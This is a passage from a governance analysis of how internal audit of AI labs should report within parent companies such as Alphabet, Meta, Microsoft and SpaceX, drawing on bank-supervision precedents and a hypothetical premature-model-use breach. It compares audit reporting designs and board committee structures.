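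Alphabet created a second committee, the *Risk and Compliance Committee*, in October 2025, as it had agreed to do in a settlement with shareholders who sued over antitrust compliance. The committee's charter covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. A dangerous model could fall under several of these, but the committee has no stated power over releases.

The same three directors sit on Alphabet's audit committee and its new risk committee, according to the company's proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting (Alphabet, 2026). Roger Ferguson, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, chairs both. A safety finding reported to one committee therefore reaches the directors on the other, but an auditor who criticises the risk committee is criticising the people who oversee her department. The audit committee met 13 times in 2025 and the risk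 committee met once, though the risk committee's charter now requires at least four meetings a year.

At Meta, one committee oversees both internal audit and AI compliance. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) also shows that an officer can be much better protected when a regulator requires it. Meta must run a privacy programme under a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission. The committee approves or rejects management's choice of the employees who run the programme, and only a majority vote of the committee can remove them. For the head of internal audit, the committee only reviews "any process of appointment and/or replacement".

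The committee has a lot to do. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists three members from May 2026. They are responsible for internal audit and generative AI, as well as the accounts, tax, privacy, cybersecurity and young users' well-being. AI comes under "product compliance", so an executive might argue that a model only employees have used isn't a product yet and is therefore outside the committee's remit. The directors could reply that they also oversee the company's policies for managing risk.

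Under its *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), Meta's separate strategy committee advises the board on balancing growth against risk and has no role in overseeing internal audit. Most of the directors who assess new products therefore have no say over the auditors' jobs, although one, John Arnold, also sits on the committee that oversees internal audit.

Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, separates oversight of internal audit and responsible AI more clearly. Microsoft reported in its 2025 proxy statement that its Audit Committee oversees internal audit and reviews its assessment every quarter. A different committee oversees responsible AI, along with climate change, trade, human rights and other subjects. If auditors found that Microsoft AI had skipped a test, the finding would normally go to the Audit Committee, and someone would have to make sure that the committee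 overseeing responsible AI also saw it.

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed its shares on 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX's listing filing, the *S-1/A*, says Elon Musk can elect a majority of the board through his special shares. This makes SpaceX a "controlled company", like Meta and Anthropic, so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Meta chose to have one anyway, but SpaceX told investors it would use the exemption. Only its audit committee has to be entirely independent, as Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) reported.

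Under the IIA's preferred arrangement, internal audit would therefore report administratively to a chief executive whom the directors can't easily restrain. Before the listing, three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, objected in *Letter to SpaceX re* that Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chair, and that only votes he controlled could remove him.

Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* reports that Randy Glein, the expected chair of the audit committee, was an observer on SpaceX's board for more than 16 years before he joined it. He may know the company very well, but he might find it hard to challenge people he has worked with for so long. It also reports that another director, Antonio Gracias, runs an investment firm involved in computing leases worth about $20.2 billion with xAI subsidiaries. An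 auditor checking whether xAI was paying too much for its computers would be examining a director's business.

### How bank supervisors treat groups

Many banks belong to groups that also sell insurance or trade securities, so supervisors have had to decide when a bank can share its parent's auditors.

The Basel Committee's 2012 guidance gives the board of each bank in a group two options. The bank can have its own internal audit function, which is accountable to the bank's board and also reports to the group's head of internal audit. Or it can use the group's auditors, provided they do enough work at the bank for its directors to meet their legal duties. The directors still have to judge whether that work is sufficient. The Committee allows banks to share auditors partly because it wants a consistent approach across each group.

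The OCC is stricter with the large national banks under its heightened standards. These banks may adopt their parent's entire risk governance framework, including its internal audit arrangements, only if bank and parent have substantially the same risks. A bank meets this condition if it holds at least 95% of the group's assets, averaged over four quarters. Otherwise, it can try to show the OCC through other evidence that the risks are substantially the same, or use parts of the parent's framework in consultation with the agency.

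An audit plan designed for the group will cover the bank's main risks if the bank is nearly the whole group. If the bank is only 40% of the group, the parent may neglect those risks or accept a loss that the group could survive but the bank could not.

None of the four labs accounts for 95% of its parent's assets, so none could rely entirely on its parent's arrangements under a similar rule. But assets are a poor measure for a lab, because a model that could help with cyberattacks may add little to the balance sheet. A better test would be whether the parent also ranks the lab's most serious risks among its own highest.

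British law goes furthest towards separation. Since 2019 the largest retail banks have had to keep ordinary customers' deposits in a "ring-fenced" bank, separate from the group's investment banking. This bank must be able to make decisions independently of the rest of the group, and it can't depend on resources that would disappear if another group company became insolvent. It may still share support staff, including auditors, through a service company that could keep operating in a crisis.

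Ring-fencing is meant to protect depositors from losses elsewhere in a banking group. An AI lab may also need protection from its parent, for example if the parent's sales staff want a model before the safety team has finished testing it. But the lab can endanger the public on its own, and separating it completely might free it from managers at the parent who would have restrained it.

Danske Bank's Estonian branch shows how little a head office may know about a small, unusual business. The branch had no independent board, used a separate IT system, and kept many of its documents in Estonian or Russian. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of its foreign customers, and investigators considered much of this money suspicious. Only after an employee reported concerns did group auditors visit, in early 2014, and they confirmed serious problems. The bank did not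 finish closing the accounts until early 2016.

The group's auditors were distant enough from the branch's managers to criticise them, but that distance also kept them from noticing the problem early. A parent company's auditors could find it just as hard to follow an AI lab with its own computing clusters, code and vocabulary.

### Group audit covers the lab

Suppose the AI developer in the earlier example is a lab inside a technology company. The 140 engineers have used the new model too early, and the parent company's phone assistant, which runs on that model, is due to launch in three weeks.

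If group audit covers the lab directly, the lab's chief executive has much less power over the auditors, because he doesn't decide the bonus of the group's chief audit executive and she has little reason to hope for a job at the lab. Her department probably also has specialists in access controls, who could compare the logs with the test report without understanding the tests.

The auditors might never look at the early use of the model, though. With only five audits of the lab a year, they might choose payroll, purchasing, office security, tax credits and the protection of model weights. If they did find it, they might rate it on the group's usual scale, where "high" means a possible loss of $500 million. They would then rate the finding low because no harm followed, without the lab's chief executive having to ask them to.

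Even a high rating might get little attention. The group's 240 audits a year come to 60 a quarter, so an audit committee that gives internal audit half an hour each quarter has 30 seconds for each audit. The directors will see only what the group's chief audit executive selects for them.

Auditors who are independent of the lab aren't necessarily independent of its parent company. The parent's chief executive wants the assistant on sale in three weeks, and the group's chief audit executive may depend on him as much as a standalone developer's auditor depends on that company's chief executive. The launch also matters to a much larger business.

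### The lab has an audit head who reports to group audit

The parent could instead station ten auditors at the lab under a head of audit who reports to the group's chief audit executive. This team would learn how the lab works, attend its launch meetings and have time for 24 audits a year. The lab's chief executive still couldn't dismiss the head of audit or cut her pay.

The lab's head of audit has a weaker position under the Standards than her title suggests, because the main protections go to the chief audit executive. If the group has a single internal audit function, its chief audit executive works at the parent, and the lab's head of audit is a senior member of that executive's staff. The board would have to authorise the chief audit executive's dismissal, but not necessarily that of the lab's head of audit. The conditions on private meetings with directors wouldn't automatically cover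 her either.

In the example, the auditor would find the breach, rate it high and report it to her boss. He or she might leave it out of the quarterly report because it looks small next to a tax dispute. The directors then wouldn't know about the breach, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

Budget cuts are also harder to see. The group's chief audit executive could move three of the lab's ten auditors to a new accounting project without reducing the total budget that the audit committee approved. The committee would notice only if the audit plan showed the lab's audits separately.

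### The lab has its own function and board line

In the third design, the lab has its own chief audit executive, who reports functionally to the lab's board. She would have the Standards' full protections. The lab's directors would oversee only one business and would probably hear about the 140 engineers within days.

A lab inside a large technology company may have no suitable board for its internal auditor to report to. A division has no board of its own, and the board of a wholly owned subsidiary may consist of the parent's executives. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a subsidiary are generally expected to manage it in the parent's interest. If the parent's finance director and the lab's chief executive were two of the three directors, the auditor would in effect be reporting to management.

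Independent directors would help, but the parent could replace them because it owns all the shares. They also might be unable to postpone the launch of a phone assistant that another part of the group sells. British ring-fencing law, by contrast, requires that the ring-fenced bank be able to make its own decisions.

Parent companies may not want to give a lab that much autonomy. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for more, and in 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended without an agreement. Google later merged the lab with its own AI research team, which made a separate board less likely.

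This design makes more sense for a lab that has outside shareholders or that a regulator requires to be separate. For a wholly owned lab, it could produce an auditor who reports to a nominal board and has less influence over the parent than the group's auditors have.

### Combining local auditors with access to the parent's board

A lab without independent directors would probably do best if it had its own audit team within group audit and the team's head reported directly to a committee of the parent's board. This resembles the Basel Committee's first option, with the parent's committee replacing the bank's board. The group's chief audit executive would supervise the team's methods and quality but couldn't decide alone what the directors hear about the lab.

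The committee would approve a separate audit plan and budget for the lab, so that moving three auditors elsewhere would need the committee's consent. The team would rate safety findings by the possible harm to the public as well as the cost to the group. Every finding it rated high would go to the committee in the team's own words, with any disagreement from the group's chief audit executive attached.

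In the example, the directors would then learn about the breach before the launch. The parent's board also has authority over the phone business, which the lab's own board might lack. The parent's board could postpone the assistant or release it with an older model while the safety team checked whether staff had used other models too early.

Each parent company would have to adapt the reporting line differently. Alphabet's audit and risk committees have the same members, so one report would reach both. Microsoft would need to send safety findings to two committees and decide which one follows up. At SpaceX, the line should run to the audit committee, because it is the only committee that Nasdaq's rules require to be fully independent of management.

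Meta's directors could protect the head of the lab's audit team by extending the company's existing rule on privacy officers to her, so that only a majority vote of the Audit & Privacy Committee could remove her. They should give the head of group internal audit the same protection, since an executive who can't dismiss the lab's auditor might put pressure on her boss instead.
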